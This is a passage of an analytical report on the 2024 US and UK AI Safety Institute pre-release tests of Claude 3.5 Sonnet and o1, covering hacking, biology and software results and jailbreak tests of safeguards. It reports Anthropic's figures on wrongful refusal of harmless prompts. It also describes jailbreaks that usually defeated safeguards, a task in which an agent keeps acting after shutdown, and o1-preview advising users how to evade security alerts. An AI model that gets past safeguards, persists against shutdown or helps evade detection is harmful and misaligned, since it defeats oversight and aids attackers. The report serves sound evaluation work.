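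The opposite happened in general reasoning. The new Sonnet scored 87% on four problems about profitability, whereas GPT-4o scored 37%. The new model may well have been better at reasoning, but without those problems its lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 12 points to about five.

UK AISI also reviewed some of the agent's work by hand. When removing duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, the new Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, but it did not first test its programs on a small part of the data or measure which steps were slow. It often submitted the first reasonable idea instead of working through the problem systematically. Prompting it to test its work might have produced better results.

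UK AISI did not run some tasks as many times as it had intended, and it may have recorded some technical failures as failures of the model. It believed it had fixed most of these problems but warned that some might remain. A program scored all the tasks and staff did not check every attempt, so a correct solution with a small formatting error could also have counted as a failure.

### Safeguards

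Both institutes used jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, to try to make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Most of the jailbreaks came from public sources or the institutes' earlier work, and the testers changed them little or not at all for the new model.

Some of the harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection. UK AISI also used part of a private set of 115 requests for help with crimes, which it had developed in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. It added tasks from AgentHarm, a collection it had built with the company Gray Swan AI. Each task requires an agent to do something harmful in several steps, using simulated tools.

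#### How the institutes graded the answers

Both institutes had a language model grade the answers because there were too many for staff to read. UK AISI's grader decided only whether an answer complied with the request and gave some relevant information. It did not check whether the information was correct, except on the AgentHarm tasks, where the score also reflected how well the agent had performed the task. Staff checked samples by hand and agreed with the grader more than 90% of the time.

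US AISI instead scored answers from 1 (no help at all) to 5 (exceptionally complete). An early version of its grader gave top marks to answers that staff did not find very helpful. Staff graded 50 answers themselves and adjusted the grader's instructions to bring its scores closer to theirs. The final version gave the same score as staff on 32 of the 50 answers and came within one point on 47. It might agree with staff less often on new answers, since they had tuned it on these 50.

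US AISI used a helpful-only version of the new Sonnet for grading so that the grader would not refuse to read harmful material. Anthropic had therefore given at least one of the institutes such a version, although US AISI mentions no other use of it.

#### What they found

Both institutes found that known attacks still worked on most harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the model's answers to US AISI's requests received the lowest score. With each of the four attacks US AISI reported, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests.

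Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so that it complies but gives poor answers. UK AISI checked for this by applying its main attack to harmless graduate-level science questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed.

The new Sonnet resisted some attacks better than its predecessor and others worse. UK AISI's main attack, which it had developed for the older model, worked somewhat less often on the new one. This may only mean that the attack suited the new model less well, and a determined attacker would have had time to adapt it.

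Other developers' models had the same weakness. When UK AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024, it found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards. The joint test covered only the defences built into the system the institutes received, not the other ways a developer can prevent misuse.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers have since got better at training models to resist attacks, and they increasingly combine several layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage.

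### Anthropic's response

Anthropic published its own account of the model's risks, the *Model Card Addendum*, at launch, four weeks before the institutes' findings became public. It named the two institutes and METR as outside testers but did not describe their findings. Anthropic already had their initial findings but did not say whether it had changed anything because of them.

Anthropic kept the model at "ASL-2" after its own tests. This is the second of the AI Safety Levels it uses to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic found stronger abilities in every risk area it tested, including biology and hacking, but none that required the next level's stricter safeguards. This is compatible with the institutes' results, although Anthropic judged the model against its own thresholds and the institutes set none.

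Anthropic reported a clearer improvement in programming than the institutes had found in their tests of other kinds of work. The new Sonnet solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 33.4% for the June version. The institutes used so few tasks that they could easily have missed a gain of this size.

Anthropic also measured how the model responded to requests without a jailbreak. It correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic prompts in one dataset, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. It also wrongly refused fewer of the harmless prompts in that dataset, 5.3% compared with 11.0%. Making the model less likely to refuse legitimate requests apparently also led it to let more harmful ones through.

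The main new feature in the release was "computer use", the ability to read a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. The institutes' published tests did not cover it, because the agents in those tests worked through written commands and code. Anthropic had its own staff and independent outside testers look for ways to misuse it, and concluded that its existing evaluations captured the risks well enough. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the model succeeded 14.9% of the time, or 22% when allowed more steps, while humans succeeded about 72% of the time. With success rates this low, computer use probably added little danger, but the addendum does not say what the outside testers found.

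### Outside readers

The trade news service MLex was cautious about calling the testing "joint". Its report, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), put the word in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel. It also pointed out that only the American biology results had appeared.

In issue *AI #91* of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called the model "slightly more dangerous than before" and remarked that people often get around such safeguards in practice as well. He quoted a summary by Divyansh Kaushik, who interpreted UK AISI's tests as showing that the model needed human intervention for complex challenges. In fact, the model failed all three tasks even with human help.

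The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was much more alarmed. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, it called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It argued that in any other industry a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and later versions would be delayed. It noted that Anthropic was known for taking safety more seriously than its competitors, which made the result more worrying for the rest of the industry. It wanted Congress, at a minimum, to formally authorise US AISI and empower it to continue its work.

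The group was right that the safeguards failed, but it overstated the biology results. It relied on the questions about DNA and protein sequences, where the model, using ordinary software, slightly outperformed experts, and left out the three question sets on which experts did significantly better. The comparison with a recall also wrongly assumes that there was a pass-or-fail standard. The institutes had set none, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release.

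## The test of OpenAI's o1, late 2024

On 5 December 2024, about six weeks after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. US AISI and UK AISI tested it before release and shared their findings with OpenAI. They published the results on 18 December in a technical report and a shorter announcement, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They concluded that o1 performed largely on par with existing models, except for some additional ability in cryptography challenges. However, the early version they tested had faults that probably lowered its scores.

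US AISI and UK AISI again tested capabilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with four public models: o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer Sonnet often performed best of the four.

This time the institutes did not test safeguards. They gave no reason, but the version they received lacked some of the mitigations OpenAI planned for the public release. They did not specify which ones. Attacks on this version would have shown little about the public version's safeguards. Weaker safeguards may also have helped the capability tests by making refusals rarer.

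### Faults in tool use

An agent has to write each proposed action in a fixed format so that the scaffold can turn it into a command. The early version of o1 had problems with this. A model that finds a way to exploit a weakness but cannot produce a valid command gets the same score as a model that finds none.

US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors. After running the full set of tests, they still found some faults, so they went back to their development tasks, made the faults less frequent and ran the full set again. The published scores reflect these repairs, but the institutes warned that a version of o1 more optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

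UK AISI had debugged its software agent on the new Sonnet and GPT-4o, and it did little beyond fixing serious errors. It used only one type of agent for the cybersecurity tasks and did not specialise it for o1. It said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Low scores may therefore partly reflect the agent's setup, though high scores still show that o1 could do the tasks.

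METR, which tested o1 separately, had similar trouble. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes this estimate from OpenAI's system card, the company's document on the model's risks. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, and US AISI and UK AISI did not say whether OpenAI had told them.

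### Cybersecurity

US AISI used the 40 public Cybench challenges again, with the same limits on attempts and messages. Some of the older models' scores changed slightly from the first report.

| Model | Average success in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| New Sonnet | 29.8% | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 14 of 40 (35%) |
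| June Sonnet | 26.2% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

For 24 of the challenges, the first human team to solve each one had needed at most 75 minutes. All 18 that o1 solved were among these, and no model solved any of the other 16. o1 kept solving challenges late in its message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress, so a larger allowance might have increased its lead.

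#### Comparing the models task by task

The lead of four challenges, or 10 percentage points, at first appears well within the margin of error. US AISI calculated a standard error of 8.0 points for o1 and 7.6 for the best reference model. If the two scores came from separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the difference would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points.

But both models attempted the same 40 challenges. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the choice of challenges, and a harder set would probably have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared uncertainty by looking at the difference between the models on each challenge. Since o1 solved everything that any reference model solved, the comparison with the new Sonnet looks like this:

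| | New Sonnet solved it | New Sonnet failed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 solved it | 14 | 4 |
| o1 failed | 0 | 22 |

The difference is 1 on four challenges and 0 on the other 36. Its average is 0.1, or 10 points, and its standard deviation is 0.3. In this report, the institutes divided the standard deviation by the square root of one less than the number of tasks, which gives a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √39, or about 4.8 points. This is less than half the standard error from the unpaired calculation, so the paired comparison is considerably more informative.

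The lead is now about twice its standard error, but it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers often treat two standard errors as enough, but that rule of thumb is unreliable here because the models differed on only four challenges, all in o1's favour. If the two models were equally good, each of the four would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all four would favour o1 would be (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, and the chance that all four would favour the same model, whichever it was, would be twice that. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 0.125. With none against it, o1 would have needed six challenges in its favour to reach significance, since five would have given a p-value of 0.0625.

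The count of four also depends somewhat on luck. Three were the cryptography challenges that no reference model solved. o1 solved one of them on all ten attempts, another on three and the last on only one. If its true chance on the last one was 10% per attempt, it would have failed all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). o1 also solved one web challenge only once, although three reference models solved it more often, so with slightly worse luck it would not have solved everything that the others did.

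Luck is not a plausible explanation for o1's result on the challenge it solved ten times out of ten, because the four reference models failed that challenge on all 40 of their attempts. o1 was clearly better at that problem, and perhaps at cryptography more generally, but the results are weak evidence that it would do better on a new set of hacking challenges.

#### Review by CISA and the NSA

An automatic score shows whether an agent found the flag, but not how close it came or what went wrong. US AISI therefore had specialists read the transcripts, which record each model's steps. These specialists included its own staff and people from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications.

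According to US AISI and UK AISI, the specialists gave their opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench challenges were. They also assessed the strengths and weaknesses of o1 and the reference models, and how these might carry over to real hacking. The transcripts came from public challenges, but the specialists could compare them with real operations that outsiders rarely see.

The institutes published none of the specialists' conclusions, so readers can't tell whether the specialists considered the cryptography gains useful to an attacker, or whether they agreed with one another. Their review may have influenced US AISI's overall judgement that o1 was on par with existing models, but the published evidence for that judgement consists mainly of scores.

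#### The British tasks

On UK AISI's 47 challenges, o1 did no better than the models already available. At the "technical non-expert" level, it solved 79% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, while the new Sonnet solved 90%. If this level still had 29 tasks, as in the first test, o1 solved 23 and the new Sonnet 26.

US AISI and UK AISI gave two different scores for o1 at the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice". In the summary of their cybersecurity findings, o1 and the best reference model both scored 46%. In the detailed results, o1 scored 36% on 13 tasks and the new Sonnet 46%. The detailed results are probably more accurate, because they also gave 36% and 46% in their announcement.

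36% is not a possible score on 13 tasks either. Five solved tasks would be 38% and six would be 46%. The first test had 14 tasks at this level, and five of 14 is 36%, so UK AISI may have divided by 14. Or it may have copied the figure from o1's score on vulnerability discovery alone, which was also 36%. NIST updated its web page for the announcement on 4 February 2025 without noting what had changed, and neither institute appears to have published a correction. The difference is probably one task, and o1 is not ahead in either version.

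The report contains other similar errors. For example, it gives o1 a Pass@10 score of 60% on UK AISI's three apprentice-level operating-system tasks, but the only possible scores on three tasks are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. None of these errors changes the overall findings, but they make small differences in the British figures unreliable.

The results for separate skills also showed no clear advance:

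| Skill, at non-expert level | o1 | New Sonnet | June Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operations | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Working in operating systems | 60% | 72% | 64% |

All of these differences were within the margin of error. On tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved none that every reference model had failed. It failed one non-expert task on all ten attempts, while each version of Sonnet solved it once. The new Sonnet also solved a harder exploitation task, at the level of an experienced practitioner, which o1 did not solve.

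o1 could handle the simplest tasks in planning and carrying out longer attacks, but it failed all those at apprentice level or above. UK AISI again warned that its suite did not test this ability comprehensively. Models have since improved considerably. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

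In additional testing, UK AISI found that o1-preview could warn users when a technique it recommended might trigger a security alert, and advise them on how to avoid triggering it. Such advice could help a real attacker more than solving a puzzle would, and flag-based scoring does not measure it. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same but did not report a direct test.

### Biology

US AISI gave o1 the same five sets of LAB-Bench questions on practical laboratory research that it had used in the first test. It found that o1 was about as good as human experts at interpreting tables and weaker than they were on the other four sets. The two institutes said that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted US AISI. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

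Software tools significantly raised o1's score on the 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, bringing it close to the experts' score. The tools helped only marginally on the 33 questions about cloning DNA.

US AISI improved o1's result on the cloning questions by asking each one 20 times and taking the most common answer. With this majority vote and the tools, o1 matched the human experts. If a model picks the right option in nine of 20 trials and spreads the other 11 about evenly over three wrong options, its average accuracy is only 45%, but the right answer wins the vote. Voting does not help when a model consistently prefers the same wrong answer, so the improvement suggests that many of o1's mistakes on these questions varied from trial to trial.

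A majority vote is also more realistic than Pass@10 for some uses, because the user doesn't need to be able to recognise a correct answer. But it takes many trials. The 33 cloning questions required 660, and US AISI did not try voting on the sequence questions because they would have required 12,000. "Matched" is a rough description, since there were only 33 cloning questions.

US AISI also followed its earlier recommendation to use open-ended questions, rewriting five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the models had to produce the answers themselves. US AISI found that o1 and most of the reference models generally scored lower on the rewritten questions. The exception was a group about how many pieces an enzyme would cut a DNA sequence into. US AISI suspected that answer options gave little help there, because the models either found the cutting sites or did not.

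Part of the drop may come from strict marking. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. In a multiple-choice test, a model that calculates 380 can pick the nearest option. This makes it hard to tell whether o1 had relied on eliminating options or had understood the method and made small counting errors, which a biologist could often tolerate.

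US AISI remained uncertain about how any of these results translated into real-world risk. It again called for uplift studies in laboratories.

### Software and AI development

On the American machine-learning tasks, o1 scored 48% on average, about the same as the best reference models, the new Sonnet and o1-preview, which both scored 49%. The scale was the same as in the first test, but US AISI had doubled the attempts per task to ten and raised the limit from 60 messages to 100. It also required the agent to work for at least 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool use before submitting a solution.

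US AISI described nine tasks, but its table of results omits the one on predicting house prices, and the published averages cover only the other eight. o1 came first on two of these. It scored 41% on the task of making a language model produce text faster, while the next-best model scored 14%.

When US AISI counted only each model's best attempt at each task, o1's average rose to 81%, compared with 78% for o1-preview and 73% for the new Sonnet. The margins of error overlap. The measure also slightly overstates every model's performance, because US AISI picked the best attempt using the same data it used for scoring.

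UK AISI found a larger gap, this time with o1 behind. On software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 67% for the new Sonnet. In general reasoning, o1 scored 57%, about the same as o1-preview's 58%. Both o1 and the new Sonnet scored 2% on machine learning tasks, where UK AISI counted an attempt as a success only if it earned at least 80% of the possible score.

Some of the results for single attempts help to explain o1's uneven performance:

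| Task family | o1 | o1-preview | New Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a simple web interface for a program | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Repairing servers with complex faults | 35% | 36% | 34% |
| Building a fake Anthropic API that steals access keys | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Using tools that might be broken | 24% | 73% | 72% |
| Finding information in saved websites and papers | 73% | 54% | 41% |
| Working out the rule behind a program's true-or-false answers | 84% | 82% | 51% |

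UK AISI used 1,000 variants of the task with tools that might be broken, so that result is unusually precise, with a standard error of about two percentage points. o1 scored far below its preview version on these tasks but did well at finding information and working out hidden rules. This pattern fits a model that reasons well but has trouble with tools, although UK AISI did not establish the cause.

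UK AISI allowed ten attempts at most tasks and three at some. On tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, o1 succeeded in 55% of single attempts, compared with 58% for the new Sonnet and 60% for o1-preview. But it solved 84% of these tasks at least once, slightly more than either of the other models.

In software engineering, the published scores for the six task families average 91% for o1 and 93% for the new Sonnet when each model has ten attempts. o1 could therefore do almost all the tasks the new Sonnet could, but less reliably. For an attacker or a developer who can check the result and try again, the gap between the models was much smaller than the gap between their single-attempt scores of 50% and 67%. The same table gives o1 a single-attempt average of 54% rather than the 50% in the summary, and UK AISI did not explain the difference.

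### OpenAI's system card

Mowshowitz reported from the system card that OpenAI rated o1 as a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. The card mentioned that OpenAI had consulted the two institutes but did not include their evaluations.

OpenAI's low cybersecurity rating for o1 fits the joint test, in which the model only narrowly outperformed public models. The institutes did not assign risk ratings, so they neither confirmed nor disputed OpenAI's. The biology results do not settle whether the medium rating for weapons was right, because US AISI tested general laboratory skills and UK AISI published no biology results.

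Soon after the release, readers noticed that o1 scored below o1-preview on several tests in the system card. Roon, a pseudonymous poster who wrote as an OpenAI employee, said the company had run its own preparedness tests, which are meant to detect dangerous capabilities, on an earlier version of o1 that "does not follow instructions as well". He said the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way.

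Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published results for a weaker model under the name of the one it was releasing. He thought poor elicitation had lowered the scores further and that o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas, though he would have been surprised by a high one. OpenAI had described its evaluations as a lower bound on the risk, but Mowshowitz replied that a company needs an upper bound to decide whether a model is safe.

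He also hoped that the two institutes had been able to test the released version, but they had not. US AISI and UK AISI described the model they tested as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" in one place, but elsewhere made clear that it was an early version without the full mitigations. It may have been similar to the version OpenAI used for its own tests, since both had trouble following instructions or formats, but neither OpenAI nor the institutes confirmed this. The agreement between their results therefore supports OpenAI's ratings less strongly than it would if either side had tested the final model.

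The system card covered safeguards, which the institutes had left out. According to Mowshowitz, the version OpenAI tested resisted 94% of the attacks devised by human testers, but it did worse than o1-preview on StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreaks. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded somewhat more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving better answers once someone had got past its defences. Mowshowitz could not tell which version of o1 the contest had used.

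## How the institutes divided the work and shared what they had

US AISI and UK AISI mostly worked in parallel in the two exercises of late 2024, which they presented as joint tests. They said they "ran independent tests" of each model and advised each other on methods and on how to interpret the findings. They described no case in which one institute ran a test for the other.

| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
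|---|---|---|
| Biology (both models) | LAB-Bench, a public set of questions | Tested, but findings withheld |
| Cybersecurity (both models) | Cybench, 40 public challenges; for o1, specialists also read the transcripts | 47 challenges, 32 of them private; for Sonnet, also three tasks with human help |
| Software and AI development (both models) | MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning tasks | Its own suite, drawn from public and private sources |
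| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Public HarmBench requests | HarmBench, AgentHarm and private requests for help with crimes |

Both institutes covered every domain, so they did not divide the work by subject. They used largely different tasks, though, and some topics appeared in only one institute's tests. For o1, only UK AISI reported a group of tasks in which the agent had to ensure that a program would still write a certain value to a file after the agent was shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop it.

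### Access to the models

Each institute relied on its own arrangements with the developers. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they planned more extensive tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". They did not mention either institute passing a model to the other. One institute can also lose access without the other. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model from the British institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

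It is also unclear whether the two institutes had equally deep access in 2024. UK AISI did not name the model that graded its answers. It may have had the same helpful-only version of the new Sonnet as US AISI, or it may have found another model that would not refuse to process harmful material.

### Software

The clearest example of shared tools is Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations that UK AISI developed and released as open-source software in May 2024. It has ready-made parts for giving tasks to a model, running an agent and scoring the results. US AISI adapted Cybench and MLAgentBench to work with it.

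US AISI's use of Inspect, the British testing framework, was a practical step towards the "interoperable" programme that the two governments had promised in April, because each institute can run tests that the other has written for Inspect. Anyone can download the software, though, so US AISI did not need the memorandum to use it. Its choice shows that the American staff found Inspect useful, but is little evidence of what the institutes shared in private.

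Both institutes let their cybersecurity agents use Ghidra, a free program from the US National Security Agency for reverse-engineering other software. They also ran these agents on the same security-focused version of Linux.

The institutes' settings may still have differed. On Cybench, US AISI limited the number of messages and stopped any command that ran for more than 180 seconds. UK AISI did not publish these limits for its challenges, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were tighter or looser.

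### Tasks and jailbreaks

US AISI took its tasks from public benchmarks, which other researchers can also run. Their scores might not match exactly, because US AISI fixed bugs in some Cybench challenges and changed MLAgentBench considerably.

UK AISI described only a few of its private cybersecurity challenges. The technical report on the Sonnet test lists several public sources for the institute's software tasks, including GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and Sad Servers, a collection of broken computers to repair. Other software tasks came from a private collection belonging to METR. NIST's summary of the test nevertheless called the software tasks "privately developed".

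Outsiders can check results on public tasks, while private tasks help show whether a model has memorised solutions. US AISI had no private cybersecurity challenges, so any check for memorisation depended on UK AISI's. The institutes did not report that UK AISI shared its private challenges with US AISI. UK AISI had some reason not to, since each additional copy makes a leak more likely, and a leaked challenge could end up in a model's training data.

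UK AISI was more open with its jailbreaks. It gave US AISI a prompt it had developed against the June version of Sonnet, and both institutes tried it on the new version with harmful requests from the same three HarmBench categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities.

The institutes tried the same attack separately and graded the answers differently, and both found that it usually worked. UK AISI found that the model complied in 78% of single attempts, and that 98% of the requests succeeded at least once in five attempts. US AISI graded the quality of the answers and gave at least half of them 4 or 5 out of 5. These figures are compatible because an answer could count as compliant for UK AISI and still be too incomplete to earn a 4 from US AISI.

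US AISI also tested a public jailbreak that UK AISI had slightly modified. UK AISI did not include this version in its own results, so it appears only in the US results. The institutes did not mention US AISI sharing any jailbreaks with UK AISI.

### What two sets of hacking tasks added

Cybersecurity offers the best view of what the overlap achieved, because both institutes published detailed results from different challenges. They also measured difficulty differently.

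US AISI noted that Cybench mainly covers two of the nine skills in the British classification, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. UK AISI also tested network operations, work within operating systems, and the ability to plan and carry out longer attacks. A model could therefore do well on Cybench and still be weak at other parts of a real attack.

The two sets of results for the upgraded Sonnet were broadly consistent. The model had a small lead on the British challenges but none on Cybench. The lead is therefore less convincing as a sign of modest progress in hacking than it might have seemed if UK AISI had tested alone.

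Both sets of results also showed roughly the same limit to the models' abilities, with success falling sharply on the harder challenges. The two difficulty scales would be hard to convert into each other. But a quirk of either scale is unlikely to explain the pattern, because one is based on competition times and the other mainly on expert judgement.

On Cybench, o1 solved four more challenges than the new Sonnet, but it solved about three fewer British tasks at the non-expert level and perhaps one fewer at the apprentice level. In total, o1 solved 46 or 47 of about 82 tasks and the new Sonnet solved 46, so o1 had little or no lead once the British tasks were included. This tally is crude because it gives easy and difficult tasks the same weight.

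Subject matter may explain part of the disagreement. The three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved were about cryptography, which is not a separate skill in the British classification. At least one British task appears to have involved cryptography, since it is named after a method for making digital signatures. Both versions of Sonnet also solved that task, so it could not show an advantage for o1.

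The difference in agents may also have affected the results. If the American agent handled o1's problems with tool use better than the British agent did, o1 would have scored higher on Cybench for reasons unrelated to the challenges. The institutes did not report running any of the same cybersecurity challenges, so the published results cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from the agents and how much from the tasks.

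The disagreement was still informative. A reader might have concluded that o1 was better at hacking than any public model from the Cybench results alone, or slightly worse than the new Sonnet from the British results alone. Together, the results support the institutes' more cautious overall conclusion.

The agreement between the institutes' scores for Sonnet is only limited evidence that the scores are accurate, because both institutes used the same general type of agent, had limited time and relied on capture-the-flag challenges. If that type of agent failed to bring out a model's full ability, both sets of scores would be too low, even if they agreed.

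### Published and withheld findings

The institutes published one technical report for each test, with separate sections for American and British results. UK AISI also published the same summary of the Sonnet findings as NIST. These documents came out only after the models did:

| Step | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives initial findings | Before 22 October 2024 | Before 5 December 2024 |
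| Developer releases the model | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes publish their report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Time between release and report | 28 days | 13 days |

The developers therefore knew at least some of the results at launch, before their customers did. The institutes published their findings on OpenAI's o1 almost two weeks after the *o1 System Card* (2024) came out.

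It is not public exactly when the developers received the findings, so it is hard to judge how much time they had to act on them before launch, for example by adding safeguards. The institutes also described these findings as "initial", so Anthropic and OpenAI may have seen somewhat different scores from the ones in the final reports.

#### How long the institutes had the models

US AISI and UK AISI described the length of their access to both o1 and the new Sonnet only as "a limited period". If US AISI's access began after it announced its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, it had the new Sonnet for less than eight weeks before launch.

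The testing period may have been shorter, but the one possible clue is a date that is probably a mistake. The institutes' description of the tested models gives 10 October as the new Sonnet's release date, although Anthropic released it on 22 October. If the institutes received that version on 10 October, they had 12 days with it before launch. That would be enough for what UK AISI called a standard test, but not for an elevated one.

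#### The missing biology results

UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports. The institutes wrote that UK AISI was not publishing them "at this time" and gave no reason. NIST's summary of the Sonnet test still had the same wording when it was last updated in March 2025.

UK AISI lists biological misuse among the risks it evaluates, so the missing results do not mean that it had little interest in the subject. It may have been concerned that people planning an attack would learn from detailed results which model to use and what help to ask for.

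Withholding such results may be sensible, but it leaves a large gap in the public evidence. The American tests deliberately left out knowledge of biological weapons. If the British tests went further, outsiders cannot see the results most relevant to that danger. They also cannot check whether the two institutes agreed, though they can for cybersecurity.

It is unclear who else saw the British findings. The institutes said they had shared initial findings with both developers, but did not say whether these included UK AISI's work on biology. US AISI may also have seen the British findings, since the institutes discussed how to interpret their results, though a developer's contract could have limited what they exchanged.

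The institutes also withheld the details of their jailbreaks, which would have helped people who wanted to misuse the model. A footnote explains that they named the attacks independently, so UK AISI's "Known Attack #1" is US AISI's "Attack 1B". US AISI published the full instructions for its automatic grader, so other researchers could examine how it had judged the answers. UK AISI described its grader but did not publish the instructions.

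### Parallel tests or a division of labour

Independent tests give each institute some protection against the other's mistakes. A fault like the timeouts in UK AISI's Python tool would not affect tests that another team runs with different tools. Shared software weakens this protection, because an undetected error in Inspect could distort the results of every institute that uses it.

Each institute can also draw on specialists in its own government, as US AISI did with CISA and the NSA, and UK AISI with the Home Office. These specialists may not be free to share everything they know with a foreign partner. The two institutes noted that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that some of the relevant responsibilities differ between the two countries. A British test of safeguards may therefore miss something that matters to American officials.

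Both institutes worked on capture-the-flag hacking challenges while other important topics got little or no testing. Neither tested social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up access, although both listed it as a subject for future work. In the o1 test, only two of UK AISI's tasks involved writing or using malicious code. If US AISI had taken over all the standard hacking challenges, British staff could have spent more time on these gaps.

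Both institutes wanted to run uplift studies, which can take several weeks. Dividing the work would not have let them complete such a study if a developer provided a model only shortly before launch. Each institute would also have had to trust the other's results more, because it would no longer have had its own to compare them with.

The institutes had come closest to dividing the work in June 2024, when UK AISI alone tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with US AISI. This saved US AISI staff the work of testing and Anthropic the work of supporting a second team. But US AISI had to rely on the British results, with none of its own to compare them with.

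Duplicating work seems most valuable for private tests of the most serious dangers, where outsiders cannot check for mistakes and each government may know something the other doesn't. It is harder to justify for automated tests on public benchmarks, since many other researchers can run those once the model is released. For those, the institutes could both run a small set of common tasks and divide up the rest. Comparing their results on the common tasks would show how much the scores depended on each institute's agent and settings, which they could not tell from the cybersecurity results on o1.

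## What the two 2024 tests could not show

In both reports, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to take them as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. They wrote that judging the size and likelihood of a risk would also require considering many factors they had not tested. Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks".

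### Which way the limits push the results

Most of the limits that the institutes stated make the models look less capable than they were, but not all of them do:

| Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Short access | Understates abilities and overstates the strength of safeguards |
| One agent design | Understates abilities; can distort comparisons between models either way |
| Spending far below the cost of human labour | Understates abilities compared with humans |
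| Few hard tasks | Hides differences between stronger models |
| Narrow range of subjects | Leaves some risks out altogether |
| Pre-release version | Could go either way |

The institutes had not adapted their attacks to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the attacks' high success rates are best read as a minimum.

The choice of agent probably helped Claude in both British comparisons. It may have exaggerated the new Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o in the first test and made o1 look worse compared with the new Sonnet in the second.

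Low spending matters because an attacker may be willing to pay for more attempts. Suppose a human expert would charge $500 for a task, while a model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time. Ten attempts would give about a 10% chance of at least one success. An attacker who spent the expert's fee on the model could make 250 attempts and have a 92% chance. More attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding on each one. The new Sonnet tended to succeed every time or never on the Cybench hacking challenges, so more attempts would have helped it less.

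In the o1 test, only two of UK AISI's 47 hacking tasks required an expert's skill, and none required a nation state's. UK AISI considered it inherently difficult to write automatic tests at the nation-state level, because real attackers at that level have so much skill and money. The shortage of hard tasks mattered little in 2024, when the models still failed most apprentice-level tasks, but the same suite could not have distinguished between two much stronger models.

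Faults in how the early version of o1 used tools lowered its scores. It also lacked safeguards that the public version had, which may have made it more willing to help. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned of a "bait-and-switch" in which testers examine one model and the public gets another. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI did this deliberately. UK AISI still thought a more sophisticated approach would be to test models at intervals throughout their lives, for instance after significant updates.

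Some features of the tests make them easier than a real attack. A capture-the-flag task always contains a weakness to find, and usually nobody is defending the system. The models may also have scored higher by memorising solutions to public tasks. The institutes may therefore have overestimated how well the models would do in a real attack, even if they underestimated what the models could do on the tasks.

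### How much a small set of tasks can establish

The new Sonnet solved five of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks, or 36%. Each task is scored 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is √(0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.48. The standard error is 0.48 ÷ √14, or about 13 percentage points.

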